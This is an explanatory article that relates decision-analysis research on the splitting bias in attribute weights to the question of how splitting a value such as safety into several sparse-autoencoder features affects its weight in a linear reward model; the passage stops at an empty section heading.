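# Does splitting a value into more features increase its weight in a reward model?

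## What a weight is and what it means to split a value

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answers so that developers can train the system to give answers that score well. Some reward models measure many features of an answer, multiply each by a number, its weight, and add up the results. Decision analysts have long compared houses, traffic plans and energy policies in the same way. People tend to give an objective more weight when the analyst lists it as several items instead of one, an effect known as the splitting bias. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) describes an early experiment on this effect. Similarly, safety might count for more, or for less, in a reward model only because the model represents it with many features.

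A reward might have two features, one for safety and one for style, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The coefficient, the number that multiplies the feature, is 2 for safety and 1 for style. If a user asks for help with a fraud, a clumsy refusal scores 2 and polished instructions score 1, so the refusal ranks higher.

The single safety feature could be replaced by four: protecting private data, refusing to help with violence, refusing to help with fraud, and avoiding insults. If all four are active on every safe answer, the clumsy refusal's score rises from 2 to 8 when each coefficient is 2, and stays at 2 when each is 0.5. If only the fraud feature is active on a refusal about fraud, the score stays at 2 when each coefficient is 2, but falls to 0.5 when each is 0.5, and the polished instructions then score higher. How much safety counts therefore depends on which features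 are active together and what coefficients they end up with, as well as on the number of features.

### Weights in decision analysis

Decision analysis has a precise definition of a weight. In the additive value model, which Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, sets out, the overall value of an option x is

v(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(x)

An attribute is one listed aspect on which a person scores the options. The term vᵢ(x) is option x's score on attribute i, from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The attribute's weight, wᵢ, is how much it is worth to move the attribute from its worst level to its best, compared with the same move on the other attributes. Analysts usually scale the weights to add up to one.

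*Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) illustrates this with a house purchase. The buyer imagines owning a house that is the worst on every count: it costs £220,000, lies far from the centre, has no character and measures 500 square feet. A fairy godmother offers to improve one thing at a time. The buyer first chooses £100,000 off the price, which is given a weight of 1. The move to the centre comes next at 0.85, then 200 more square feet at 0.5, and character at 0.3. The weights work as exchange rates, so the extra space is worth half as much as the price cut. If the offer had been only 20 more square feet, the weight on space would have been far smaller. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) gives the general rule: the greater an attribute's range, the greater its weight has to be.

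A weight in this sense can differ a good deal from how important something sounds. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to *The Green Book*, the British government's manual for appraising policies, gives the example of choosing a family car. Safety matters greatly to the buyers, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it hardly helps to choose between them. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns against giving safety a very high weight just because of its name. Morton expects decision makers to ask "how come safety has such a low weight?" and suggests that analysts speak of the weight of a swing from worst to best.

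When there are many attributes, analysts arrange them in a tree. For example, Pöyhönen reproduces a tree for traffic plans in Helsinki that groups attributes such as pollution and urban scenery under broader objectives such as the environment. An objective's weight is defined as the sum of the weights of the attributes below it.

Addition is valid only under preferential independence, which means roughly that the value of improving one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others. Morton gives the example of a buyer who wants both a nearby park and a swimming pool, but who cares much less about the pool once there is a park. Both are for exercise, so the remedy is to replace them with a single criterion for exercise. Morton also asks that criteria not duplicate each other. A careful analyst therefore removes double counting before anyone sets a weight. When a reward model learns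 its own features, this step is missing unless somebody adds it.

### Reward models and sparse autoencoders

Developers usually train a reward model on human choices. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model turns the scores r of two answers a and b into a probability that the person prefers a:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

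If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over all the pairs, and training adjusts the model to make this loss small. The loss depends only on differences between scores. The coefficients don't have to add up to one, unlike in decision analysis. Doubling all of them keeps the ranking of answers the same but moves the predicted probabilities further from 50 per cent. The weight of safety in such a model is therefore meaningful only relative to another weight, such as that of style.

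In an ordinary reward model, the last step before the score works on a list of thousands of numbers, the model's internal activity, which a human reader cannot interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few recognisable parts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the underlying idea as

f(x) = Σ zᵢ(x) aᵢ

Here f(x) is the internal activity for a text x, aᵢ is a fixed direction for one feature, and zᵢ(x) is that feature's activation, which is zero when the feature is absent. A headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon should activate features for tennis, each player, England and a one-sided victory, and leave nearly all the others at zero. The autoencoder learns the directions and the activations together. One half computes the activations from f(x), the other half reconstructs f(x) from them,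 and training reduces the reconstruction error. A common variant enforces sparsity by keeping only the K largest activations and setting the rest to zero. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and it has many more directions than f(x) has numbers. Training does not specify which features to find, so people or another language model label them afterwards by reading the texts that activate them.

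A linear reward over such features is

r = Σ wᵢ zᵢ

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model of this form trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Its formula looks just like the additive value model, but its coefficients come from fitting rather than from asking a person what a move from worst to best is worth. The activations also have no common range. SARM's feature for harmful actions and advice has a coefficient of −0.000877, which is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the activations. If every activation of that feature were twice as large and the coefficient half as large, all the rewards would stay the same.

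### Copies, exclusive parts and partial overlap

One value often has several dictionary features. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used 32 safety features from a dictionary of 16,384, including ones for data privacy, harmful stereotypes, refusals of illegal requests, disrespectful language and cybercrime. The researchers chose the number 32, and also tried 16 and 64. In *SparseRM* (2025), four of the ten most prominent features for truthfulness concern whether a statement is correct. One of the four responds to untrue remarks and another to negation or disagreement.

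Some features for the same value are copies, which are active together and carry the same signal. For example, whenever an answer turns down a harmful request, one feature might respond to the apology and another to the refusal that follows. Peng and colleagues note that no method can separate two underlying features that always occur together in the data, so perfect copies are probably rare and near copies are more likely in practice.

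Exclusive parts each cover a different kind of case and are never active together. One feature responds when an answer withholds a stranger's credit card details, another when an answer declines to explain how to build a bomb. A user normally asks for one or the other. (A long conversation could contain both, so this too is an idealisation.)

Features partially overlap when they are sometimes active together and sometimes alone. The simplest example is a parent feature that is active whenever a narrower child feature is, and in other cases as well. SARM seems to contain something close to this: besides the feature for harmful actions and advice, it has one for instructions to commit illegal actions, with a coefficient of −0.000546. Going by the labels, a guide to credit card fraud should activate both. At equal activations, it would then lose about 1.6 times as many points as harmful advice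 that breaks no law. The labels don't show how often the two features are active together, which would have to be counted over many answers.

### Coefficient, total weight and influence

People use the word "weight" for at least three quantities, and splitting a value can push them in different directions.

The coefficient wᵢ belongs to a single feature, and it is what someone sees on opening the model.

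The total weight of a value is the change in the reward when the value goes from absent to fully present in an answer. It equals Σ wᵢ Δzᵢ, summed over the value's features, where wᵢ is the coefficient of feature i and Δzᵢ is the change in its activation. This is the closest equivalent to a weight in decision analysis, where an objective's weight is the sum of the weights below it. That rule holds for copies, because every activation changes and the coefficients add up. It fails for exclusive parts, because only one activation changes, so the total weight is the coefficient of that part, or an average over the kinds of case if the parts differ. For example, a traffic plan can do well on pollution and scenery at once, but an answer to a question about fraud has no occasion to also refuse a bomb recipe.

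A value's influence is the standard deviation of its whole contribution to the reward over some set of answers. It therefore depends on the answers as well as the model. If every answer in the set is equally safe, safety has no influence on the ranking, however large its total weight. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes the same gap between weight and influence in indices that rank countries and universities. In its example, a dean rates staff by a plain average of three indicators, for publications, teaching and administrative work. The paper measures each indicator's importance by its squared correlation with the average. If the indicators are uncorrelated but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, the importance of publications is 0.78 and that of each of the others is 0.11. (The paper prints 1/63, but its own variances give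 1/9.) The gap can remain even when the variances are equal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each has an importance of 0.66, nearly three times the 0.23 for publications, although all three have the same weight.

If a value has k features, each with coefficient w, standard deviation s and correlation ρ with each of the others, the same arithmetic gives a joint influence of w·s·√(k + k(k−1)ρ). Four identical features (ρ = 1) have four times the influence of one feature, and four uncorrelated features (ρ = 0) have twice the influence.

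The table returns to the opening example. Every activation is 0 or 1, and style keeps its coefficient of 1 throughout.

| How the reward represents safety | Coefficient of each safety feature | Sum of coefficients | Answers in which safety is present | Total weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 1.00 |
| Four copies | 2 | 8 | 50% | 8 | 4.00 |
| Four copies | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 1.00 |
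| Four exclusive parts | 2 | 8 | 50% | 2 | 1.00 |
| Four exclusive parts | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Four copies, mostly safe answers | 0.75 | 3 | 95% | 3 | 0.65 |

In the last row, the coefficient has dropped from 2 to 0.75, the total weight has risen by half, and the influence has fallen by about a third. So "the weight of safety went down" is true if "weight" means the coefficient or the influence, but false if it means the total weight. The sum of the coefficients is not a reliable substitute for the total weight. With a coefficient of 2 on each feature, the sum is 8 for both four copies and four exclusive parts, although safety counts four times as much with the copies.

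### The neutral baseline and silent changes

We need to know what a split should do before we can say it has distorted a reward. Pöyhönen gives the usual standard for decision analysis, which is that weights should stay the same when an analyst divides an attribute or rearranges the tree. Applied to a reward model, this means that a value's total weight should stay the same if a split only redescribes the value. In the strictest case, the value's contribution to every answer stays the same, so its influence over a given set of answers does too, and only the coefficients differ. Copies of the original feature then have coefficients that add up to the old one, while mutually exclusive parts each get the full old coefficient. If a parent feature already covers every case, it can keep the old coefficient and its children get zero.

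Many splits do more than describe the same value in more detail. The four new features might catch leaks of private data that the single safety feature missed, and the reward for those answers should then change. Or a developer might look at the list and decide that helping with violence is worse than an insult. The total weight can change for good reasons like these, so a departure from the baseline doesn't prove an error. Under the baseline, the number of features alone is not a reason to change the total weight.

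A change is silent when no one chose it and no single coefficient shows it. If a developer raises the coefficient of a lone safety feature from 2 to 3, someone chose the change and anyone can see it in the coefficient. If training instead produces four copies of the feature at 0.75 each, their total weight is also 3, but a reader of the list sees style at the top with 1 and four safety entries below it, and may well conclude that the model gives more weight to style. To find the change, the reader has to decide which features belong to safety and add up their coefficients. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rate the relevance of candidate features to safety from 1 to 5, and kept only those rated 5. If they had also kept those rated 4, more features would have counted as safety, even though the reward model would have been exactly the same.

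## Experiments in which people weighted split attributes

Decision analysts have given people the same decision with a shorter and a longer list of attributes to test whether they keep an objective's weight constant. In a 1988 experiment, Weber and colleagues used value trees that divided three objectives into three, four, five or six attributes. With four or five, at least one objective had more attributes than another. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree under several weighting techniques.

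The effect was somewhat smaller when people judged complete options, such as whole job offers (holistic techniques), than when they weighted each attribute directly (decomposed techniques). In holistic techniques, the analyst calculates which weights would best reproduce people's judgements. The holistic result is more relevant to reward models because people who compare two AI answers also judge each answer as a whole. The parallel is loose, though, because a job offer in an experiment usually comes as a list of attributes and an AI answer doesn't.

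In a second experiment published the same year, Borcherding and von Winterfeldt also found different weights for split and unsplit objectives. They found that under branch-by-branch weighting, an objective gets more weight when it is higher in the tree. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, counted five studies of splitting, all of which reported a difference. These studies are not fully independent, because von Winterfeldt co-wrote the two from 1988 and Raimo Hämäläinen co-wrote the other three, one of which reanalysed data from earlier experiments.

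Most of this evidence concerns non-hierarchical weighting, in which people weight all the lowest-level attributes at once and the analyst adds up the results for each objective. Hierarchical weighting goes branch by branch. In an example from Pöyhönen, a person gives two objectives 0.30 and 0.70, then divides the first branch 0.40 to 0.60, and the analyst multiplies down the tree to get final weights of 0.12 and 0.18. A person who works from the top down settles an objective's total before weighting its parts, so extra parts have less opportunity to raise it. (Marttunen and colleagues describe an opposite distortion there, the asymmetry bias, in which each attribute in a large branch gets too little weight.)

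### Group averages and individual people

In Pöyhönen's thesis, a group of subjects gave one objective an average weight of 0.47 and the other 0.53. The first objective's average rose to 0.64 when the tree listed it as four attributes and the second as two. One subject was almost perfectly consistent, with a weight of 0.77 before the split and 0.79 after it.

The averages are close to equal shares, which would be 0.50 for each of two objectives and 0.67 for four attributes out of six. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that averages of weights tend towards even weights whatever the individuals think. If half of a group gives safety 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, a weight nobody in the group gave. They call the earlier experiments' use of such averages to draw conclusions about individuals flawed.

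The criticism is right about the size of the effect, but averaging alone can't create the effect. If each person's four parts add up to that person's original weight, the average parts must add up to the original average. So if the same people or comparable groups answered both versions, a rise from 0.47 to 0.64 means that some people's weights changed. We can't tell from the averages whether everyone's weight rose by 0.17 or a third of the group's weights rose by 0.5 and the rest didn't change.

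Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, looked at individuals and found that splitting an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it, and can change which attribute ranks first. The weight does rise on average, but because it falls for some people, an analyst can't correct one person's weights by subtracting the group's average bias.

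### Residents and students

Most of the participants in these studies were students with no stake in the decision. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, compared university students with local residents in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system. Both groups weighted attributes in trees with different structures, and the researchers tested whether instruction and training would remove the splitting bias. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents showed it, and the total weight they gave an attribute grew in proportion to the number of its sub-attributes.

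When weights have to add up to one, an objective's weight can't keep growing in proportion to the number of attributes it is split into. A weight of 0.4, for example, could double but not triple. The points that people give before the analyst rescales them could stay proportional, however. Suppose a resident gives 50 points each to recreation, fish stocks and flood protection, so that recreation has a third of the weight. If the analyst splits recreation into boating, swimming and beaches, and the resident gives 50 points to each of these, recreation has 150 points out of 250, or a weight of 0.6.

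These results may not show that training works on educated people. Marttunen and colleagues note that some of the students treated the task as a calculation exercise and tried to minimise the bias. A student who remembers giving 40 points to recreation can give 10 to each of its four parts and show no bias, without thinking about any of the parts. *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 2000) also reports that people show less bias when they understand the method and know about the biases, but Pöyhönen's thesis describes those groups as small and the results as very preliminary. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the splitting bias appeared even among people who were told to avoid it.

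The residents' results may be the better guide to how the public answers a questionnaire from an organisation. Pöyhönen points out that the laboratory set-up resembles a survey, in which people fill in weights on paper and no one discusses the results with them. These experiments are less informative about long consultations with an analyst.

### Why a longer list gets more weight

Weber and colleagues attribute the effect to salience and availability, meaning that people more easily notice and recall details that the list spells out. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, give the example of a person choosing a flat, where the analyst splits "character" into the attractiveness of the neighbourhood and the look of the building. Someone who saw only the word "character" might have thought of the building alone. They also cite experiments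 in which people named only about half as many objectives as they later recognised as relevant from a list, so a detailed list can remind people of many objectives they would otherwise miss.

People may also fail to lower the weight of each part enough to match its smaller range. Going from the worst to the best neighbourhood is a smaller improvement than going from the worst to the best on character as a whole, so it should get a smaller weight. Experiments have found that people adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. Marttunen and colleagues note that this alone could produce the splitting bias, since each part would keep too much of the whole attribute's weight.

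Pöyhönen's explanation is instead that people's numbers reflect little more than a ranking. In a method called SMART, people start by giving 10 points to the least important attribute, and a typical set of answers for four attributes is 10, 20, 40 and 70. In swing weighting, they start by giving 100 points to the most important one, and the same person may then answer 70, 80, 90 and 100. The order is the same, but the top attribute has 0.50 of the total weight under SMART and only 0.29 under swing weighting. People seem to start from the number they are given and move away from it in roughly even steps.

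People showed the same habit when they answered in words. In one of Pöyhönen's experiments, the phrase "strongly more important" stood for a ratio of 5 on one scale and 2.33 on another. People chose it about equally often on both scales, in 22 and 18 per cent of their answers.

This habit produces a splitting bias once the analyst normalises the answers, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to one. Suppose someone comparing jobs gives salary 100 points and working conditions 80, so that conditions have a weight of 0.44. The analyst then splits conditions into hours, colleagues, commute and office. A consistent person would give these about 20 points each, and normalisation would leave the total weight of conditions at about 0.44. Someone used to answering between 70 and 100 might give them 80, 80, 70 and 70, and conditions would then have 300 points out of 400, or 0.75. Salary's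 weight would fall from 0.56 to 0.25, although the person still gives it 100 points.

Some methods also directly limit the weights people can give. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular method in which people compare attributes two at a time, usually uses a scale from 1 to 9. Marttunen and colleagues cite a calculation that, on this scale, no attribute can have a weight above 0.75 if there are four attributes, or above 0.50 if there are ten. With ten attributes, a buyer who cares about price more than everything else combined can't express that.

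### The equal-share anchor

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, offer perhaps the most useful explanation for making predictions. They propose that a person starts by giving every attribute in a group equal weight, then adjusts towards their real preferences but stops too early, so the final weights are too close to one another. Morton and Fasolo see the splitting bias as one case of partition dependence, people's wider tendency to spread money, probabilities or weights fairly evenly over whatever categories they are given.

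A simple linear version of the idea needs only one extra number. Let W be the true weight of an objective, k the number of attributes that represent it, n the number of attributes on the whole list, and α the strength of the anchor, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (equal shares and nothing else). The weight that the person states for the objective is then

stated weight = (1 − α)W + α(k/n)

In an example with three objectives, the true weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the anchor has half strength. With one attribute each, the first objective gets a weight of half of 0.4 plus half of 1/3, which is 0.37. If the analyst splits the first objective into four attributes and leaves the other two alone, it has four of the six attributes and gets a weight of half of 0.4 plus half of 4/6, which is 0.53. The table gives the results for other anchor strengths.

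| Attributes for the first objective | Its equal share | No anchor (α = 0) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | Equal shares only (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The unsplit weight is wrong too. At half strength it is 0.03 too low, and the weight after a split into four is 0.13 too high. An experimenter who took the unsplit answer as the truth would put the error at 0.17. (Statisticians who penalise large coefficients create a similar pull, usually towards zero instead of equal shares.)

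Jacobi and Hobbs also use the model to correct weights. They asked employees of an electric utility to weight environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system, once hierarchically and once non-hierarchically. The results gave evidence of the kind of bias the model predicts. They then estimated what each person's weights would have been without the anchor, and analysed how the ranking of the plans changed and how much value a decision maker would lose by relying on the uncorrected weights.

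The linear version shows why two sets of weights help. In the hierarchical task, the person first weights the three objectives alone, so the first objective's equal share is 1/3 and the stated weight is 0.37. In the non-hierarchical task the equal share is 4/6 and the stated weight is 0.53. The true weight is the same in both, so the difference between the answers, 0.167 before rounding, must come from the difference between the equal shares, 0.333. Dividing one by the other gives α = 0.5. The true weight follows by turning the formula around:

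W = (stated weight − α(k/n)) / (1 − α)

With a stated weight of 0.533, this gives (0.533 − 0.333) / 0.5 = 0.4.

This correction depends heavily on α. For the same stated weight, assuming an α of 0.25 instead of 0.5 would have given a true weight of 0.49, and assuming 0.6 would have given 0.33. When α is 1, the formula cannot recover the true weight, because the person's answers depend only on how many attributes are listed. This would be the case for a resident who gave every attribute the same number of points, unless the attributes really did matter equally.

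The pull towards equal weights also seems to vary in strength with the method. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, had 146 university students weight attributes for choosing a form of public transport, using five methods. The weights were less equal under the Analytic Hierarchy Process and the best-worst method, which both compare attributes with one another, than under SMART, swing weighting and point allocation. Hierarchical weighting reduced the pull in all five methods, by different amounts. The calculation above assumes a single α for both formats, so it will give the wrong answer if the pull differs between them.

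Weber and colleagues' data rule out the extreme version of the model, in which people weight all attributes equally. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the subjects weighted attributes unevenly, and the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest rose considerably as the number of attributes increased. These results are still compatible with a partial anchor. In the example above, splitting the first objective's weight of 0.4 into four weights of 0.1 raises the true ratio from 1.33 to 3. With the anchor at half strength, the stated ratio also rises, from 1.16 to 1.75.

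Some people lower an objective's weight after it is split, which is harder to explain with the model. If the analyst splits only one objective, that objective's equal share always goes up, so a constant anchor can only raise its weight. Careless answers could account for some of the decreases, and rankings can too.

### Rank-based weights

Some methods ask only for a ranking and calculate the weights from it. One of them, SMARTER, uses rank-order-centroid weights, which are the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. With n attributes, the one in place i gets

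wᵢ = (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

Two attributes therefore get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and three get 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The calculation does not depend on how far apart the attributes are.

Suppose a person choosing a train service has true weights of 0.7 for cost and 0.3 for comfort. They rank cost first, and a formula that converts ranks into weights gives comfort 0.25. The analyst then splits comfort into seating and quiet, each with a true weight of 0.15. The person correctly ranks both below cost, and the formula gives them 0.28 and 0.11, which raises comfort's total to 0.39. Splitting comfort into four parts, all ranked below cost, would have raised its total to 0.54, more than the weight of cost. The person has been consistent and made no psychological error. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed that rank-based methods can easily produce a bias in this way.

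The same formula can also lower a weight. Another passenger has true weights of 0.55 for comfort and 0.45 for cost, so comfort ranks first and the formula gives it 0.75. If comfort is split evenly into seating and quiet, each has a true weight of 0.275 and ranks below cost, so comfort's total falls to 0.39. The two passengers disagree about which objective matters more, but after the split the formula gives them identical weights.

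If Pöyhönen is right that ordinary numerical answers mostly express a ranking, people who think they are giving exact weights may be doing something like this in their heads. This would help explain why her experiments found changes in both directions. It would also mean an analyst can't remove the bias just by asking for numbers instead of ranks.

### Whether it is a bias

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, define a cognitive bias as a systematic difference between a person's answer and the correct answer according to a formal rule. Here the rule is that the weight of an objective equals the sum of the weights of its parts. Someone who gives character a weight of 0.2 as a single item but a total of 0.35 as two items breaks this rule, so at least one of the answers must be wrong, though the rule doesn't determine which.

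The longer list may give the more accurate weight, although the usual name, "splitting bias", implies that the shorter one does. If a buyer had forgotten about the neighbourhood, 0.2 was too low and the longer list corrected it. The two versions may also mean different things to the person answering. Marttunen and colleagues cite an early warning that people may not treat the abstract label of an objective as equivalent to the concrete attributes below it. They also say that when two methods give different weights, we can't know which set is closer to the person's real opinion. No experiment has had access to the true weights, so none has directly measured the error of either answer.

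In the train example, splitting comfort raised its weight from 0.25 to 0.39. This made the weight less accurate for the passenger whose true weight is 0.3, but would make it more accurate for one whose true weight is 0.45. Both passengers would give the same rankings, so an experimenter who saw only their answers would record the same splitting bias for both.

Some evidence counts against reminding as the whole explanation. If splitting an objective only reminded people of parts they had forgotten, its weight should rise by however much those parts are worth, which would be a lot for some objectives and almost nothing for others. But the residents in Hämäläinen and Alaja's study gave weight in proportion to the number of parts. Reminding alone would explain this only if every new sub-attribute had reminded them of something equally important, which is unlikely.

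A more direct test is to show people both the coarse and the fine version before they answer. If the longer list works only by reminding people of things they would otherwise overlook, the difference should disappear. Williams et al. (2020) describe a related experiment in which people shared out a resource among income groups according to need. How the researchers had divided the groups strongly affected the shares, even when people saw both divisions and the researchers stressed that the choice between them was arbitrary. This evidence is indirect, because sharing out a resource is a different task from weighting attributes, but it suggests that many people would stay close to equal shares even when they didn't need reminding.

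An analyst can also ask the person to resolve the contradiction. Pöyhönen recommends checking how dividing an attribute changes the weights, then having the decision maker explain any inconsistency. She expects this to produce unbiased weights. It should at least make the weights consistent, though a person could satisfy that requirement by lowering the combined weight of the parts, raising the weight of the undivided attribute, or adjusting both.

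## Weights in real planning decisions

Most participants in the laboratory experiments had no stake in the decision they were weighting. To find out whether the same distortions occur in practice, Marttunen and colleagues collected the weights from 61 published environmental and energy decisions. About a third of these concerned water resources and a quarter energy planning. Stakeholders gave the weights in 33 cases and experts in 17.

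The cases are not a random sample. The first search returned more than 2,000 papers, which the researchers narrowed with further keywords. They dropped papers that didn't report weights or that used simple made-up ones, and gave priority to cases with several stakeholders. They also looked for a wide range of tree sizes and weighting methods, and included 14 Finnish and Swiss cases they already knew. This produced 230 weight profiles, each a full set of weights from one person or the average of a group. One paper supplied 25 profiles while some supplied only one, so a single analyst's habits could affect many data points.

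The trees had between 3 and 51 attributes, with an average of about 15. Only five trees had the same number of attributes in every branch. In the median tree, the largest branch had 2.5 times as many attributes as the smallest.

### Why analysts weight branch by branch

Only one of the 61 cases reported non-hierarchical weighting, where people weight all the attributes at once. Eight papers didn't give the procedure. The rest used hierarchical weighting, which goes branch by branch, usually from the main objectives down. (People can also start at the bottom, as long as they compare attributes only within a branch.)

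Analysts use hierarchies mainly to reduce the number of comparisons. Someone who compares 15 attributes two at a time has 105 pairs to judge. Sorting the attributes into three branches of five reduces this to 33 pairs, with 10 within each branch and 3 between the branches. Analysts still prefer hierarchies. Huang and Brunelli (2026), in *Pivot-Linked Elicitation*, looked at nine recent studies that used the best-worst method or a variant of it with more than ten criteria, and eight of them weighted hierarchically.

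Because of this, the 61 cases are a weak test of the splitting bias. Most of the evidence for that bias comes from non-hierarchical weighting. The study also compares different decisions with different trees, whereas the experiments compared the same people's weights before and after a split.

### Weights in small and large branches

Marttunen and colleagues selected 23 cases with branches of unequal size, which had 103 weight profiles. In 71 per cent of the profiles, the average weight of an attribute was higher in the smallest branch than in the largest. In 32 per cent, the ratio between these average weights was within about 30 per cent of the ratio between the branch sizes. If the large branch had four times as many attributes, each had about a quarter of the weight of an attribute in the small branch, so the two branches had nearly equal total weights.

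The statistical test compared the 71 per cent with the even split we would expect if attributes had the same average weight wherever they were in the tree. The result is strong evidence against that, but 71 per cent is about what we would expect if people ignored the size of a branch when they weighted it. Suppose the largest branch has 2.5 times as many attributes as the smallest, and the smallest branch's share of their combined weight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The smallest branch's attributes then have the higher average weight whenever its share is above 0.29, which happens 71 per cent of the time. The exact match is a coincidence, since real branches vary in size and real weights are not spread so evenly, but the example shows that people don't need to favour small branches to produce this result.

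A further analysis looked at where the attribute with the highest weight was. In 45 of 65 profiles, it was in the branch with the highest total, which is unsurprising. In the other 20, it was in a branch whose total was no higher than another's, and in 17 of these it was in the smallest branch. (The paper's summary gives this 85 per cent with a sample size of 65, but its own breakdown shows that the figure refers to the 20.)

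Arithmetic also explains much of this result. If a branch with two attributes has a total weight of 0.4, its heavier attribute must have at least 0.2. If a branch with five attributes has a total of 0.6, an even split gives each one 0.12, and an attribute would need more than a third of the branch's weight to outweigh the heavier one in the small branch. The top attribute can therefore be in the small branch even when people consider the large branch more important.

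### The asymmetry bias and the splitting bias

Marttunen and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of the asymmetry bias. They explain the bias with a tree in which objective A has two attributes and objective B has five. If all seven attributes are equally important, each should have a weight of 1/7, or 0.14. B's total should then be 0.71 and A's 0.29, which makes B's weight 2.5 times A's. Someone who gives A and B a weight of 0.5 each ends up with 0.25 for each of A's attributes and 0.10 for each of B's.

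To avoid this, people have to consider both the number of attributes in each branch and the range of each attribute. The researchers suggest that this may be too demanding, and they cite a wind farm study in which one stakeholder seems to have struggled even with the ranges. The stakeholder gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs.

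The splitting bias has the opposite effect and gives the longer branch too much weight. But both can come from the same habit of giving every item on a list an equal share. B would then get five-sevenths of the weight in non-hierarchical weighting, where the list has seven attributes and five belong to B, but only half in hierarchical weighting, where the list has two objectives. Which weight is wrong depends on what matters to the person.

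| What matters to the person | Correct total for B | B's total with equal shares for seven attributes | B's total with equal shares for two objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven attributes matter equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| The two objectives matter equally | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The 0.50 in the first row is an asymmetry bias, and the 0.71 in the second row is a splitting bias. If the pull towards equal shares is half as strong, both biases give B the same total of 0.61. This is too low for someone who values all seven attributes equally and uses hierarchical weighting, and too high for someone who values the two objectives equally and uses non-hierarchical weighting.

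The 71 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often people made an error. If B's five attributes are separate concerns, each as important as one of A's, B should have more weight in total. If they only describe a single concern in finer detail, each should have less weight than one of A's, and a low average in the large branch is correct. Published trees probably contain both kinds of branch, and, as in the experiments, nobody knows the participants' true weights.

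Their comparison of environmental and economic objectives has a similar problem. Environmental objectives had an average weight of 0.38 and an average of 5.7 attributes, while economic objectives had 0.22 and 3.1, so both kinds had a weight of about 0.07 per attribute. This is consistent with a splitting bias, but the attribute counts come from a larger set of cases than the weights, and one case in that larger set had 51 environmental attributes. Analysts may also list more attributes for the things participants already care about. Marttunen and colleagues think the number of attributes might explain part of the gap, but they point out that many participants were especially concerned about the environment and few would have had to pay for the projects.

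### Whether people gave equal weights

In ten cases with two to four main objectives, Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence that people often gave those objectives equal weights. Across 96 profiles, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and the lowest was more than 80 per cent of the highest in only 5 per cent of profiles. In trees with economic, social and environmental objectives at the top, where equal thirds might seem an obvious answer, the lowest weight was more than three quarters of the highest in only 5 of 55 profiles.

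They also report a weak correlation between the lowest and highest weights, which they take as further evidence against equal weighting. This is less informative because, with two main objectives, the lowest weight is always one minus the highest, so the correlation is perfectly negative whether people weight evenly or not.

These results rule out a strong pull towards equal shares in most of the profiles, but not a weak one. Suppose there are three main objectives and the equal-share anchor has a strength of 0.25. True weights of 0.09 and 0.46 would then produce stated weights of 0.15 and 0.43, the averages in the study. A strength of 0.5 doesn't fit, because a stated weight of 0.15 would require a true weight below zero.

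Real stakeholders may also have firmer opinions than students. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 stakeholders weighted objectives for the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. One of them gave energy diversity a weight of zero instead of an equal share, reasoning that a greater variety of technologies would need more staff.

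### The number of groups

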